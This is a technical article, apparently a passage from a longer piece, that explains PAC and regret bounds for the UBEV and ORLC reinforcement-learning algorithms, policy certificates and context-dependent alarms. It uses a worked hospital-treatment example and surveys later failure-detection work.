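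There are about SAH candidates for that action, and an episode can test only one of them. An advantage of ε in return changes the probability by only about ε/H, because the good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H. Detecting a difference that small takes about H²/ε² trials, so testing all the candidates takes about SAH³/ε² episodes.

UBEV's bound is therefore a factor of H larger than necessary when ε is below 1/(S²A). Its regret bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √H in the term that grows with K. A later algorithm, ORLC, has a tighter bound.

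### A worked example

Suppose a ten-day treatment problem has 20 patient states and 4 treatments. Each day without symptoms earns a reward of 1, so the maximum return is 10. With ε = 5, a policy counts as a mistake if it gives a patient, on average, over five fewer symptom-free days than the best policy would.

The first part of the bound is 20 × 4 × 10⁴ / 5² = 32,000. The factor after the dot is the smaller of 8,001 and 20, so the bound allows 32,000 × 20 = 640,000 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 800 for each of the 800 combinations of state, treatment and day. A group of hospitals that started 1,000 patients a day on the program would take 21 months to reach 640,000 patients, and the guarantee would still hold if every one of them got a policy this bad.

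The constants and logarithms make the limit much larger. With these numbers and δ = 0.05, the formulas in the paper's appendix give a limit on the order of 100 billion mistakes. The regret bound is also unhelpful in early episodes. Even without its constants, the term H²S³A² is 12.8 million, more than a learner could lose in its first million episodes if it earned nothing.

The lower-bound formula gives 3,200 for the same problem, so UBEV's 640,000 is 200 times as large. This ratio is H × S, and it falls to H only at much smaller ε. Here ε would have to be below 1/1,600 of a symptom-free day, where the bound allows about four trillion mistakes. The 3,200 is only a guide, because the lower bound's proof covers small ε and also leaves out constants.

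Someone deciding whether to let the program treat patients learns little from this about the first few years. The theorem rules out a learner that keeps making serious mistakes forever, except in a fraction δ of runs. It covers the worst problem of each size, and its proof adds up several loose inequalities, so a real run may go far better. But the limit on serious mistakes is too high to serve as a safety limit, and it doesn't restrict when they happen. UBEV also gives no warning of them. Before each episode, it computes an upper bound on the best policy's expected return but no lower bound for the policy it is about to play, so a doctor can't tell a promising policy from an untested one.

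### The simulation

Dann and colleagues compared UBEV with nine other optimistic algorithms, including UCRL2, UCFH and two versions of UCBVI. They generated random problems with 5, 50 and 200 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, and ran each algorithm for up to 10 million episodes. Taking an action in a given state usually led to one of a few next states. About 85% of the rewards were zero and the rest were random numbers between 0 and 1. All the algorithms were given the rewards in advance and used δ = 0.1, and those that required a target accuracy used ε = 0.1.

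UBEV learned significantly faster than the version of UCBVI that, according to Dann and colleagues, differed essentially only in how fast its confidence intervals shrink. They presented this as evidence that the iterated logarithm helps in practice as well as in theory.

Three of the algorithms compared with UBEV (MoRMax, Delayed Q-learning and UCFH) wait for a preset amount of data before they change their policy. With their proper settings, none would have changed its policy within 10 million episodes, even with 5 states. UCFH's published formula, for example, requires about 170 million visits to one state and action before the first update, while 10 million episodes contain only 100 million steps. Dann and colleagues therefore cut the delays by a factor of a thousand for MoRMax and Delayed Q-learning, and by a factor of a million for UCFH. This voided the three algorithms' guarantees but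 showed that the methods work in principle. UCFH needed this change even though its PAC bound has a better dependence on H than UBEV's, which shows that an algorithm with a good PAC bound can still be far from usable.

Other choices also favoured the competing algorithms. When Dann and colleagues were unsure about a constant in one of them, they picked the smaller value, which usually speeds up learning. A reviewer of their paper still asked whether the competing algorithms had been shown at their best. The reviewer quoted an earlier remark by Strehl and Littman that their own algorithm did better in experiments when it never stopped using new data.

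Constants are another reason to be cautious about the comparison with UCBVI. Under the published formula, for the 5-state problem and the full length of the simulation, UCBVI's simpler bonus stays above 10, the largest possible return, until an action has had about 30,000 visits. UBEV's bonus is then about 0.2. Little of this difference comes from the double logarithm, and most comes from the 7 in UCBVI's formula and a logarithm outside its square root. If the simulated version of UCBVI kept the 7 and the outer logarithm, UBEV's lead is due more to UCBVI's loose constants than to the shape of the intervals.

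Later experiments confirm that such constants matter. In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) proved that a 2 can replace the 7. They also reduced all three terms of UCBVI's more elaborate bonus, the main one by a factor of √2, and regret in their simulations fell by a factor of about 1.9. A rival algorithm, MVP, has a regret bound of the best possible order for any number of episodes, but with much larger constants. On a standard test problem with 5 states, its regret was still growing linearly with the number of episodes when the simulation ended.

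The UBEV simulation does not test the uniform-PAC property. Its graphs show the return of each algorithm's current policy, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for a single run on one random problem of each size. Dann and colleagues report similar results with other random seeds. One episode with a gap of 3 would lower a 1,000-episode average by 0.003, too little to see on a graph whose scale runs to 3.5. A count of the episodes above each gap size would have shown whether UBEV made hundreds of serious mistakes or hundreds of thousands.

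## ORLC: announcing a bound before each episode

UBEV does not compute a lower bound on the return of the policy it is about to play. In 2019, Dann and colleagues proposed that a learner compute this bound too and announce both the lower and upper bounds before each episode, in what they call a policy certificate. Their algorithm ORLC, short for "optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates", issues one for every episode.

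In the two-drug example, when the optimistic learner switches to the new drug, it estimates a recovery rate of 0.93. With a certificate, it would also announce that the rate may be as low as 0.07, the bottom of the drug's interval, and so up to 0.86 below the best drug's rate.

Over the next 22 patients, the true gap is 0.2 and the announced ceiling falls from 0.86 to 0.49. When the learner goes back to the old drug, the ceiling drops to 0.09, the width of that drug's interval. Throughout, the ceiling is correct but much too high, and it is highest when the learner switches to the worse drug.

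With a certificate, the people in charge can see how much reward the learner may lose by exploring in the next episode. The certificate doesn't stop the learner from exploring, so any decision to intervene is theirs.

### The IPOC bound

Before each episode k, the learner outputs its policy π_k and two certificates. The return certificate is an interval for the policy's return ρ(π_k), and the optimality certificate ε_k is an upper bound on the gap Δ_k. If patients differ in ways the learner can observe beforehand, such as age, the learner sees this information first and the certificates apply to the patient in that episode.

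An algorithm satisfies an individual policy certificate (IPOC) bound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions both hold. First, the certificates are valid, meaning that in every episode the policy's return lies inside the return certificate and ε_k ≥ Δ_k. Second, a function F limits the size of the certificates. This second condition has two versions.

- Cumulative version: for every K, the sum ε₁ + … + ε_K is at most F(K).
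- Mistake version: for every level ε > 0, the number of episodes with ε_k > ε is at most F(ε).

The definition also requires ε_k to be at least as long as the return certificate. This adds no difficulty, because an upper bound on the best return is also an upper bound on the current policy's return. The Stanford AI Lab's blog post explains that one interval can therefore serve both purposes. Its lower end is the least the policy should achieve on average, and its length is the most the policy can fall short of the best return.

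A learner could make valid but useless announcements by telling every patient that the recovery rate lies between 0 and 1 and that the gap is at most 1. The limit on size rules this out. It also forces the learner to improve its policy, because a valid ceiling is never lower than the true gap, so the ceilings can't become small unless the gaps do.

Like the gap, a certificate concerns the policy's average result, not the outcome for an individual patient.

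### What an IPOC bound implies

The mistake version is at least as strong as every guarantee discussed so far. If all certificates in a run are valid, every episode that is a mistake at level ε, meaning its gap exceeds ε, also has a certificate above ε. The number of mistakes at level ε is therefore at most the number of certificates above ε, which is at most F(ε). This holds for all ε at once, so the algorithm has a uniform-PAC bound with the same F.

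The regret bound follows from the same area calculation as before, applied to certificates instead of gaps. With the illustrative limit F(ε) = 100/ε² and a million patients, the certificates add up to at most 19,900, an average of about 0.02 per patient. Since no gap exceeds its certificate, regret is also at most 19,900.

The certificates also let the hospital find a good policy and keep it. Under the same limit, at most 10,000 certificates ever exceed 0.1, so at least one of the first 10,001 patients had a certificate of 0.1 or less. If all patients start alike, the hospital can use that patient's policy for everyone afterward. A uniform-PAC bound with the same limit also implies that at least one of those patients got a policy within 0.1 of the best, but nobody could tell which one.

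The cumulative version is weaker because it does not bound the number of large certificates. A learner that issued a certificate of 1 for patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 for everyone else, would satisfy a cumulative bound of √K while issuing infinitely many certificates of 1. The cumulative version does imply a regret bound, and it guarantees that a small certificate eventually appears, because the smallest of K certificates cannot exceed their average.

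### An older idea: learners that can decline to answer

Certificates have a forerunner in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict outputs from inputs. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework, in which a learner may answer "I don't know". An accuracy ε and a failure probability δ are fixed in advance. An adversary picks each input, and the learner either predicts the output to within ε or declines. If it declines, it observes the output, possibly with noise. A single prediction off by more than ε makes the run a failure, and at most a fraction δ of runs may fail. The number of times the learner declines must stay below a bound B(ε, δ).

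The simplest example is estimating the recovery rate of one drug. To get within 0.1 of the true rate with δ = 0.05, the learner declines to answer for the first 185 patients and afterward answers with the fraction of them who recovered.

Li and colleagues were motivated by exploration, which they illustrate with a small route-finding problem. A traveller repeatedly picks one of three routes, and the cost of each stretch follows a formula with unknown weights. An ordinary regression fitted to the middle route, which costs 13, predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two. The traveller therefore keeps taking the middle route and never finds out that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner identifies which costs the data already determine. The cost of one stretch of the top route is not yet determined, so the traveller tries that route and discovers that it is the best.

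Many reinforcement-learning algorithms of that period worked this way without using the name. R-max, for example, treats the transition probabilities of a state-action pair as unknown until it has visited the pair enough times, and it seeks out unknown pairs. Li and colleagues showed that the transition probabilities of a problem with S states and A actions are KWIK-learnable with order S²A/ε² refusals, up to a logarithmic factor.

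A KWIK learner sorts its predictions into two groups using a threshold fixed in advance, whereas an IPOC learner gives a number that can be compared with any threshold afterwards. Dann and colleagues therefore describe IPOC as, in a sense, a generalisation of KWIK. They add that existing KWIK methods for reinforcement learning have weaker learning guarantees.

KWIK research also shows that never being wrong can require declining to predict very often. Suppose a diagnosis holds exactly when all the symptoms on some unknown list are present, and there are n candidate symptoms. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to decline a number of times of order 2^(n/2). For 40 symptoms, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million refusals. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners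 that may do some of both. Like KWIK, IPOC allows no errors in a successful run. For tabular problems, ORLC shows that this requirement need not slow learning much, at least when ε is small.

### One episode of ORLC

Before each episode, ORLC works backwards from the last step, as UBEV does, and it keeps much the same statistics. Unlike UBEV, it assumes the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so it pools the data for each state and action across all steps.

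The main difference is that ORLC carries two values backwards instead of one. The optimistic value Ṽ is an upper bound on the best return still obtainable from a state. The pessimistic value V̲ is a lower bound on what the current policy will obtain from there. For each state and action at step h, ORLC computes

upper estimate = r̂ + (average Ṽ of the next state) + ψ,

lower estimate = r̂ + (average V̲ of the next state) − ψ,

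where r̂ is the average observed reward and ψ is a safety margin. It caps the upper estimate at H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay, and never lets the lower one fall below zero. The policy takes the action with the largest upper estimate, and that action's two estimates become the state's Ṽ and V̲. At the first step, they are the two ends of the certificate, and their difference is ε_k.

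Suppose a high dose on day 4 has led to a better state in 60% of cases and to continued fever in 40%. The interval is 0.7 to 0.9 for the better state and 0.2 to 0.4 for fever. Weighted by these frequencies, the lower ends average 0.5 and the upper ends 0.7. If the reward on day 4 is zero and the margin is 0.1, the interval for the high dose is 0.4 to 0.8. Its width of 0.4 is the next day's average width of 0.2 plus twice the margin, so uncertainty about later days accumulates in the certificate for the first day.

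An optimistic algorithm already computes the upper end, and the lower end needs only a second pass over the same table.

### Why the lower end is harder

For the upper end, the program estimates the average value of the next state under the best policy. The best policy does not depend on the data, so an ordinary confidence interval applies. The lower end concerns the policy that the program has just chosen. It chose that policy because the policy looked good on the data, so the same data cannot test it impartially.

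For example, a fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time. If 100 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one gives nine or more heads is about 66%. So an interval that is reliable for a coin picked in advance is unreliable for the coin that gave the most heads.

Some methods evaluate a policy from data that other policies produced, but they mostly assume that the policy does not depend on those data. They also give no upper bound on the gap, because that requires knowing something about the best policy. Evaluating every policy to find the best is infeasible, since even with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps there are about 10¹²⁰ policies.

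UCRL2 and UCFH use the usual remedy, a range around all the transition probabilities that holds for every policy, including one chosen from the data. This widens the interval by a factor of about √S. With 20 states, the interval is about 4.5 times as wide, and a learner needs about 20 times as much data to get back to the original width.

ORLC avoids most of this cost by splitting the current policy's value into two parts, the value of the best policy and the shortfall from it. An ordinary interval covers the first part, without the factor √S. The shortfall does depend on the data, but it can't exceed Ṽ − V̲ at the next step, which the program has already computed on its way back from the end. As the policy improves, the shortfall shrinks, and so does the error that it can cause. The cost appears in the margin:

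ψ = (1 + √12·σ)·φ + 45SH²φ² + W/H.

Here φ is a time-uniform half-width that shrinks roughly as 1/√n with the number of visits n, σ is the standard deviation of the next state's optimistic value, and W is the average width of the next state's interval. The factor S now multiplies φ², which shrinks roughly as 1/n, so this term becomes negligible with enough data, but its coefficient of 45SH² is large.

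### How certificates speed up learning

The lower end also improves exploration. If all the states that might follow have similar values, the program needs little data to estimate their average and can use a small bonus. UCBVI-BF, the version of UCBVI with the more elaborate bonus, therefore measures how much the next state's value varies. The bonus should depend on the variation in the true best values, but the program doesn't have those, so it uses the optimistic values and adds a correction for the difference.

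Azar and colleagues derived that correction by analyzing UCBVI's regret, which added a term of order √(H³K) to their regret bound. ORLC can compute the correction directly from V̲ and Ṽ. The true best value lies between them, so the optimistic value Ṽ is too high by at most Ṽ − V̲. The bonus is therefore smaller when the certificate is narrow, and the extra term disappears from the regret bound.

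Measuring the variation helps because the variances at successive steps, averaged over the states that the policy visits, add up to at most the variance of the total reward. With H = 10, the total reward lies between 0 and 10, so its variance is at most 100. Bounding the variance at each of the ten steps separately, by a value of order 100, would give a sum of order 1,000, which is larger by a factor of H.

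### The theorem

Theorem 4 gives a mistake IPOC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate is valid and, for all ε > 0 at once, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

times ln(1/δ) and further logarithmic factors. The table gives the comparison in Dann and colleagues, without logarithms. A dash means that the algorithm has no useful bound of that type.

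| Algorithm | Regret after K episodes | Episodes with a gap above ε | Episodes with a certificate above ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | √(SAH²K) + √(H³K) + S²AH² | – | – |
| UCFH | – | S²AH²/ε² | – |
| UBEV | √(SAH⁴K) + S²AH³ | SAH⁴/ε² + S²AH³/ε | – |
| ORLC | √(SAH²K) + S²AH³ | SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε | SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε |
| No algorithm can do better than | √(SAH²K) | SAH²/ε² | SAH²/ε² |

Dann and colleagues note that adapting UBEV to transition probabilities that are the same at every step might reduce its regret bound by a factor of √H. But the table lists a smaller bound for UBEV than its own theorem gives, since the theorem's 1/ε term is of order S³A²H⁴/ε.

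For small ε, ORLC was the first algorithm whose bound on mistakes matched the lower bound up to logarithms. The last column matters more for certificates. No gap exceeds its certificate, so any algorithm must issue at least as many large certificates as it makes mistakes. ORLC's bound in that column has the same leading term as the lower bound for learners that announce nothing, so for small ε, requiring certificates worsens the achievable bound by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

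At larger ε, the second term is larger than the first. In the ten-day treatment problem with 20 states and 4 treatments, the first term is 320 and the second is 320,000 for ε = 5. The terms are equal only at ε = 1/200 of a symptom-free day, where each is 320 million.

The full bound also includes constants and logarithms. The proof reuses the idea of "nice" episodes from UBEV's proof, and with δ = 0.1 its formula allows about 15 billion episodes that are not nice.

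The size of the second term is partly an artifact of the proof, and later analyses have reduced it. The appendix to the 2019 paper replaces one factor of H with the smaller of A and H, which reduces the 320,000 to 128,000. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) analyses a refined version of ORLC and gives a cumulative IPOC bound of order √(SAH²K) + SAŜH², where Ŝ is the largest number of states that can follow any state and action. In the example, this guarantees a certificate of 5 or less within about 32,000 episodes, or about 8,300 if each treatment can lead to only five states. The paper is about learners that get extra observations, such as a robot whose sensors also show what the same move would have done from nearby positions. If many state-action pairs give information about one another in this way, a much smaller number replaces SA in the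 bound.

For learning without certificates, the second term can be removed entirely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare algorithms in the setting where transition probabilities may change from step to step. In that setting, ORLC's regret bound has the best possible order only after about S³AH⁵ episodes, which is 3.2 billion in the example. Their modified version of MVP has a regret bound of the best possible order from the first episode. Its bound for finding one policy within 5 of the best is 3,200 episodes, compared with 3.2 million for ORLC, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Their theorems cover regret and finding one good policy, but not certificates.

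### How wide the certificates are

A bound on the number of large certificates leaves open what a doctor would see in a given month. The published formula for ψ gives a direct answer. For the treatment problem with δ = 0.1, the half-width is

φ = √( 0.52·[1.4 ln ln n + 13.4] / n ),

and the middle term of the margin is 45 × 20 × 10² × φ² = 90,000φ². It stays above 1 until the program has given a treatment in a given state about 800,000 times.

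Until then, the certificate gives no information. On day 10, a patient can earn at most 1, so a margin above 1 pushes the optimistic value up to its cap of 1 and the pessimistic value down to 0. On day 9, the same margin gives 2 and 0, and so on back to day 1, where the values are 10 and 0. Every certificate is therefore the interval from 0 to 10, and the bound on the gap is 10. All treatments are also tied at the cap, so the program's choice depends on how it breaks ties, not on what happened to earlier patients.

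Even if every patient spent all ten days in the same state on the same treatment, this phase would last for 80,000 patients. If visits were spread evenly over the 80 combinations of state and treatment, it would last for 6.4 million patients, or over 17 years at 1,000 a day.

Narrowing the interval takes longer because the margin counts twice at each step and the errors build up over ten days. By the same formula, a certificate of 5 requires about 8.5 million visits to each combination that the policy uses, unless the return is near one end of its possible range.

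Dann and colleagues describe these margins as "valid but slightly loose" and chose them to make the algorithm easier to present. In the appendix, they give a refined version, Algorithm 3, with the same theoretical guarantee. It computes several valid margins for each end of the interval and uses the smallest. One margin for the upper end is (H − h + 1)φ, which has no φ² term. On day 1, this is 10φ, which falls below 1 after about 830 visits instead of 800,000.

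The lower end is still harder to bound. Its simplest margin includes a factor of √S. On day 1 this margin is about 81φ, which falls below 1 only after 58,000 visits. Another margin starts at a similar size but shrinks towards 10φ as the intervals for later days narrow.

| Largest gap that the certificate leaves open | Main-text formula: visits to each combination | Refined version: visits to each combination |
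|---|---|---|
| 5 symptom-free days | 8.5 million | 19,000 |
| 1 symptom-free day | over 40 million | 164,000 |

The figures for the refined version assume the least favourable case, where all 20 states are equally likely to come next, and ignore the margins that use the variance, so a real run could do better. If a policy uses one treatment per state and visits all states equally often, 19,000 visits to each combination take about 38,000 patients, and 8.5 million visits take 17 million patients. These totals exclude the patients on whom the program tries other treatments.

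The certificate is therefore useful here only with the refinement. With the main-text formula, a hospital treating 1,000 patients a day would need 46 years to certify that its policy loses patients at most five of their ten days. With the refined version, it would need at least five or six weeks for the same guarantee, and about eleven months to certify a loss of at most one day. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below the desired tolerance. The wait may be tolerable for a problem with only 20 states, but patients must still be treated in the meantime, and their certificates show little more than that the program is still learning.

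### The simulation against UCBVI-BF and UBEV

Dann and colleagues also tested whether ORLC learns faster in practice, on random problems with 20 states, 4 actions and rewards like those in the UBEV simulation. They compared ORLC with UCBVI-BF, which had the tightest regret bound among earlier algorithms, and with UBEV, which had the tightest PAC bound. To make the comparison fair, they changed UBEV so that it also assumed the same transition probabilities at every step.

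ORLC reached the optimal policy much faster than the other two algorithms with 10 steps per episode, and its lead was larger with 50. Neither horizon exceeds SA = 80, so the leading terms of the regret bounds for ORLC and UCBVI-BF have the same order, which is the best possible. Dann and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to ORLC's smaller bonuses, since UCBVI-BF's bonuses come from a chain of approximations.

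The experiments used the refined version. In the main-text version, the data would not have influenced the algorithm's choices for at least the first 80,000 episodes, so the results don't carry over to it.

Part of ORLC's lead over UBEV may come from its tighter confidence intervals rather than its certificates. Its half-width φ uses a newer time-uniform interval with smaller constants. At 10,000 visits and δ = 0.1, the published formulas give a half-width of 0.029 for ORLC and 0.040 for UBEV, so ORLC needs about half as many visits for the same precision. Separating the two effects would require running UBEV with the newer interval, or ORLC without its lower bounds.

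As in the UBEV simulation, the graphs show single runs averaged over 1,000 episodes. They plot the rewards but not the certificates, so they don't show how wide the certificates were on these problems or how closely they followed the true gaps.

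## ORLC-SI: certificates as an alarm when the cases change

ORLC keeps one set of statistics for all patients, which suits a problem where every patient starts alike. Real patients differ in age, weight and medical history, and a treatment that helps most may harm a few. For such problems, Dann and colleagues developed ORLC-SI (the "SI" stands for side information) in the same 2019 paper. Before each episode, the learner receives a list of numbers about the new case, called its context, and outputs a policy and certificates for that case. The learner should soon do well on common contexts but may do badly on rare ones for much longer, so a certificate that depends on the context could act as an alarm when an unusual patient arrives.

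### A linear model of the patient

The expected reward for an action in a given state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context:

r_k(s, a) = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d.

The x's describe patient k, and the weights θ are unknown. Each state-action pair has its own weights, shared by all patients. Transition probabilities have the same form, with separate weights for each possible next state. Each patient is therefore a separate tabular problem, and the gap Δ_k compares the learner's policy with the best one for that patient.

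Suppose the context is (1, 0) for patients under 65 and (0, 1) for older patients. With one decision per patient, θ₁ is a drug's recovery rate in the younger group and θ₂ is its rate in the older group. Neither group's results affect the estimate for the other. If the context instead contains the patient's age as a number, a single weight describes the effect of age, and every patient's result affects its estimate.

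The contexts may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. Other theoretical work on contexts makes stronger assumptions or gives weaker guarantees for single episodes. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) assumes that contexts come from one fixed distribution, which excludes a sudden change in the mix of patients. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a gap for each episode but evaluates a learner by the sum of these gaps.

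### How an unfamiliar case widens the interval

ORLC-SI extends an optimistic algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori and Neu published in 2014. Before each episode, it fits the weights to all earlier data by least squares and combines them with the new patient's context to estimate rewards and transition probabilities. It then works backwards with an optimistic and a pessimistic value, as ORLC does. The half-width of the interval for a reward is

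φ = [√(λd) + √(½ ln(S(SA + A + H)/δ) + ¼ ln(det N / det λI))] · √(xᵀN⁻¹x).

N is a matrix that summarises the contexts in which the program has already taken this action in this state, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The factor after the bracket measures how unfamiliar the new context is. With the two age groups, it is 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier patients from the same group who got the drug.

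Suppose the program chooses between two drugs, and 10,000 younger and 100 older patients have taken the new one. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the bracket is 3.8. The interval for the new drug's recovery rate is then ±0.04 for the next younger patient and ±0.38 for the next older one. If the program prescribes the new drug to both, the same data give certificates of about 0.08 for the younger patient and 0.76 for the older one.

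When episodes have several steps, the margin also includes the error in the transition probabilities, multiplied by the sum of the next step's optimistic values over all states. With 10 states and 5 steps, that sum can reach 40 at the first step, although no return can exceed 5. ORLC-SI's intervals are therefore much looser than ORLC's.

Theorem 5 gives a cumulative IPOC bound, under which the first K certificates add up to at most of order

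(d_r + d_p) · √(S³AH⁴K),

for a fixed λ and up to logarithmic factors. Here d_r and d_p are the lengths of the contexts that affect rewards and transitions. As a bound on regret, it is smaller than the 2014 algorithm's by a factor of √(SAH), although the two models differ slightly. In a tabular problem, where the context is always the number 1, the bound is S × H times as large as the leading term of ORLC's.

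With 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and 11 context entries, the formula limits the sum of the certificates over 4 million episodes to 110 million. Announcing the largest possible certificate, 5, in every episode would give a sum of only 20 million. Even without its constants and logarithms, the bound doesn't restrict the certificates until about 121 million episodes, so evidence that ORLC-SI works as an alarm has to come from simulations.

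### A change in the mix of cases

Dann and colleagues simulated a problem of this size for 4 million episodes. Each context consisted of ten shares that added up to 1 and influenced the rewards. The eleventh entry was a constant, so transitions did not depend on the context. During the first 2 million episodes, four of the shares together made up less than 1% of the total on average. After that, they made up 40%. This represents rare cases becoming common, as when a regional outage causes a sudden rise in calls to a customer service centre.

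The true gap and the certificate both spiked when the cases changed, and their correlation over the run was 0.94.

The correlation doesn't test whether certificates are the right size, since certificates that were always ten times the gap would have a correlation of 1 with it. Both quantities also tend to start large and shrink as data accumulate, which alone produces some correlation. The spike is better evidence that the alarm works, because it came after 2 million episodes of learning.

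The certificate also has the advantage of coming before the treatment. Greenberg's *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead looks for falling performance in the rewards an agent has already received. That method makes few assumptions about the environment, but some patients must get worse treatment before it can detect anything.

### Counting false alarms

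A simulation with a single decision per episode shows how often such an alarm would be right. It ran for 8 million episodes, with 40 actions and contexts of ten numbers, a few of which were rarely large. The correlation between certificate and gap was 0.88. Dann and colleagues imagine a company that wants to intervene whenever the gap exceeds 0.2, and so intervenes whenever the certificate does. The gap was above 0.2 in just over 42% of those episodes.

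While the certificates are valid, no gap exceeds its certificate, so every episode with a gap above 0.2 triggers the alarm. The only possible errors are false alarms, which made up almost 58% of all alarms in this run.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how common large gaps are, which Dann and colleagues do not report. The alarm catches every large gap, so the number of alarms is the number of large gaps divided by 0.42.

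| Patients with a gap above 0.2, per 1,000 | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 14 |
| 100 | 238 | 138 |
| 400 | 952 | 552 |

If 10 patients in 1,000 have a large gap, a doctor can treat 24 patients and leave the other 976 to the program, and none of those 976 has a gap above 0.2. If 400 have a large gap, the alarm sounds for nearly everyone, and the hospital gains little over having a doctor treat every patient.

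Some of these false alarms involve gaps just below 0.2, such as 0.19. The hospital could reduce false alarms by acting only on certificates above 0.4, but the guarantee would then cover only gaps above 0.4, and the hospital would miss some patients with gaps between 0.2 and 0.4.

To save time, the simulation changed the context, policy and certificate only once every 1,000 episodes, so its 8 million episodes contain at most 8,000 distinct cases. The learner also saw the result of the same action 1,000 times in each context, while a hospital would see it once. The 42% might be different if every patient were new.

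### Drops in performance on familiar cases

A hospital could get part of this warning by checking how closely a new patient resembles earlier ones. Dann and colleagues ran ORLC on a bandit with 100 actions and no context to show what such a check would miss. Performance dropped occasionally when the learner tried an inferior action, and the certificates rose at the same time.

The reason is the same as in the two-drug example, where the certificate rose as soon as the learner switched to the less-tested drug. All the patients in that example were alike, so a check for unfamiliar patients would have flagged none of them.

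### Alarms that never stop

A cumulative bound allows infinitely many large certificates. Proposition 30 shows that, for any ε below 1, there is a problem in which ORLC-SI issues certificates of at least ε infinitely often with probability 1.

For ε = 0.2, the proof uses two types of patient, A and B, who arrive alternately. The context is (0.6, 0.4) for type A and (0.4, 0.6) for type B. Drug 1 always gives a reward equal to the first number, and drug 2 always gives a reward equal to the second. Drug 1 is therefore better by 0.2 for type A, and drug 2 is better by 0.2 for type B.

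Suppose the program has worked this out and gives each type the right drug. The data on drug 2 then come only from type B. They leave some uncertainty about type A, so the unfamiliarity factor for drug 2 in type A settles at a fixed value above zero. But det N, inside the bracket, grows with every patient who gets drug 2. The interval for drug 2 in type A therefore keeps widening until its top passes that of drug 1. The program then gives a type A patient the wrong drug, with a gap of 0.2. The same happens to type B with drug 1, and both errors recur indefinitely.

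UBEV was designed to avoid this fault, in which an action's bonus grows while the action goes unused. Here the growth comes from data on other patients, and it is slow. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the published formula implies that roughly 370 patients of each type get the worse drug in the first million, and just under 40 more of each type by the ten-millionth. A hospital would keep getting occasional, correct alarms about types of patient it had already treated by the million.

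Dann and colleagues thought an algorithm with entirely different intervals might avoid the problem. In *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, He, Zhou and Gu (2021) later removed the growing term for linear problems with one decision per episode by sorting past data into groups of limited size.

### When the model is wrong

The published graphs show single runs, and in all of these simulations the linear model was exactly right. A hospital's model would be wrong to some degree, and the alarm can then fail without any sign that it has.

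Suppose the context contains a constant and the patient's age, measured from 45 in units of 30 years. The program has given a drug to 10,000 patients, spread evenly between the ages of 30 and 60. The formula gives an interval for the drug's recovery rate of ±0.04 for a 45-year-old and ±0.21 for a 90-year-old. The second interval relies on the assumption that the straight line fitted to patients aged 30 to 60 continues to 90. If the drug is dangerous for people over 80, the true rate could be far below the interval. If the context used age groups instead of a number, the program would have no data on the 90-year-old's group, and the interval would run from 0 to 1. The strength of the alarm therefore depends on how the designers describe patients.

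A weaker assumption makes learning much slower. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) assumes only that similar contexts have similar rewards, and lets the learner abstain when a mistake could be catastrophic. Its regret bound contains a term that grows as K^((n+1)/(n+2)) for contexts described by n numbers. Ignoring constants, that term is about 1.1 million for n = 10 and K = 4 million episodes, compared with 2,000 for √K. The paper also warns that abstaining can make a system too cautious or too dependent on human supervision.

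The weights must also stay fixed. If bacteria become resistant to a drug, the drug's weights change but the patients' contexts do not. With one decision per patient, the interval's width depends on the contexts and not on the rewards, so the program would keep reporting a narrow interval around an outdated recovery rate.

### Later tests of alarms

Changes in what an action does have proved hard to detect by other means too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors of unfamiliar conditions on a trained program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several were accurate when observations were distorted or conditions switched abruptly, but they did much worse when observations arrived late or the same action began to have a different effect.

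Weaker certificates have also been developed for neural networks. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues compute a lower bound on a policy's return during training, for four simulated robots learning to move. The gap between the bound and the observed return widened when performance fluctuated and narrowed when it settled. They propose treating a large gap as a warning against deployment. They update the bound only every 20,000 steps, so it gives no separate figure for each episode, and the theorem's δ covers a single calculation rather than the whole run. The bound also relies on an estimate of how long the robot's situation depends on where it started, and is overconfident if that estimate is too low. The tasks did not change during training, so these experiments don't show how the bound would respond to new kinds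 of cases.

Alarms without a guarantee can miss failures and raise false alarms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests warning scores for OpenVLA, a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. When part of the view was blocked, one set of scores had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67. AUROC is the probability that a failure gets a higher score than a success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In some tests where the robot paused after each warning, there were about seven warnings per episode.

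In one failure described in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a simulated robot had worn fingers that its camera could not see. A monitor that stopped learning before deployment reached a score of 0.71, just under its threshold of 0.73, so it never raised an alarm. One that kept learning raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds. The case was chosen to illustrate the mechanism and is not typical, according to the paper.

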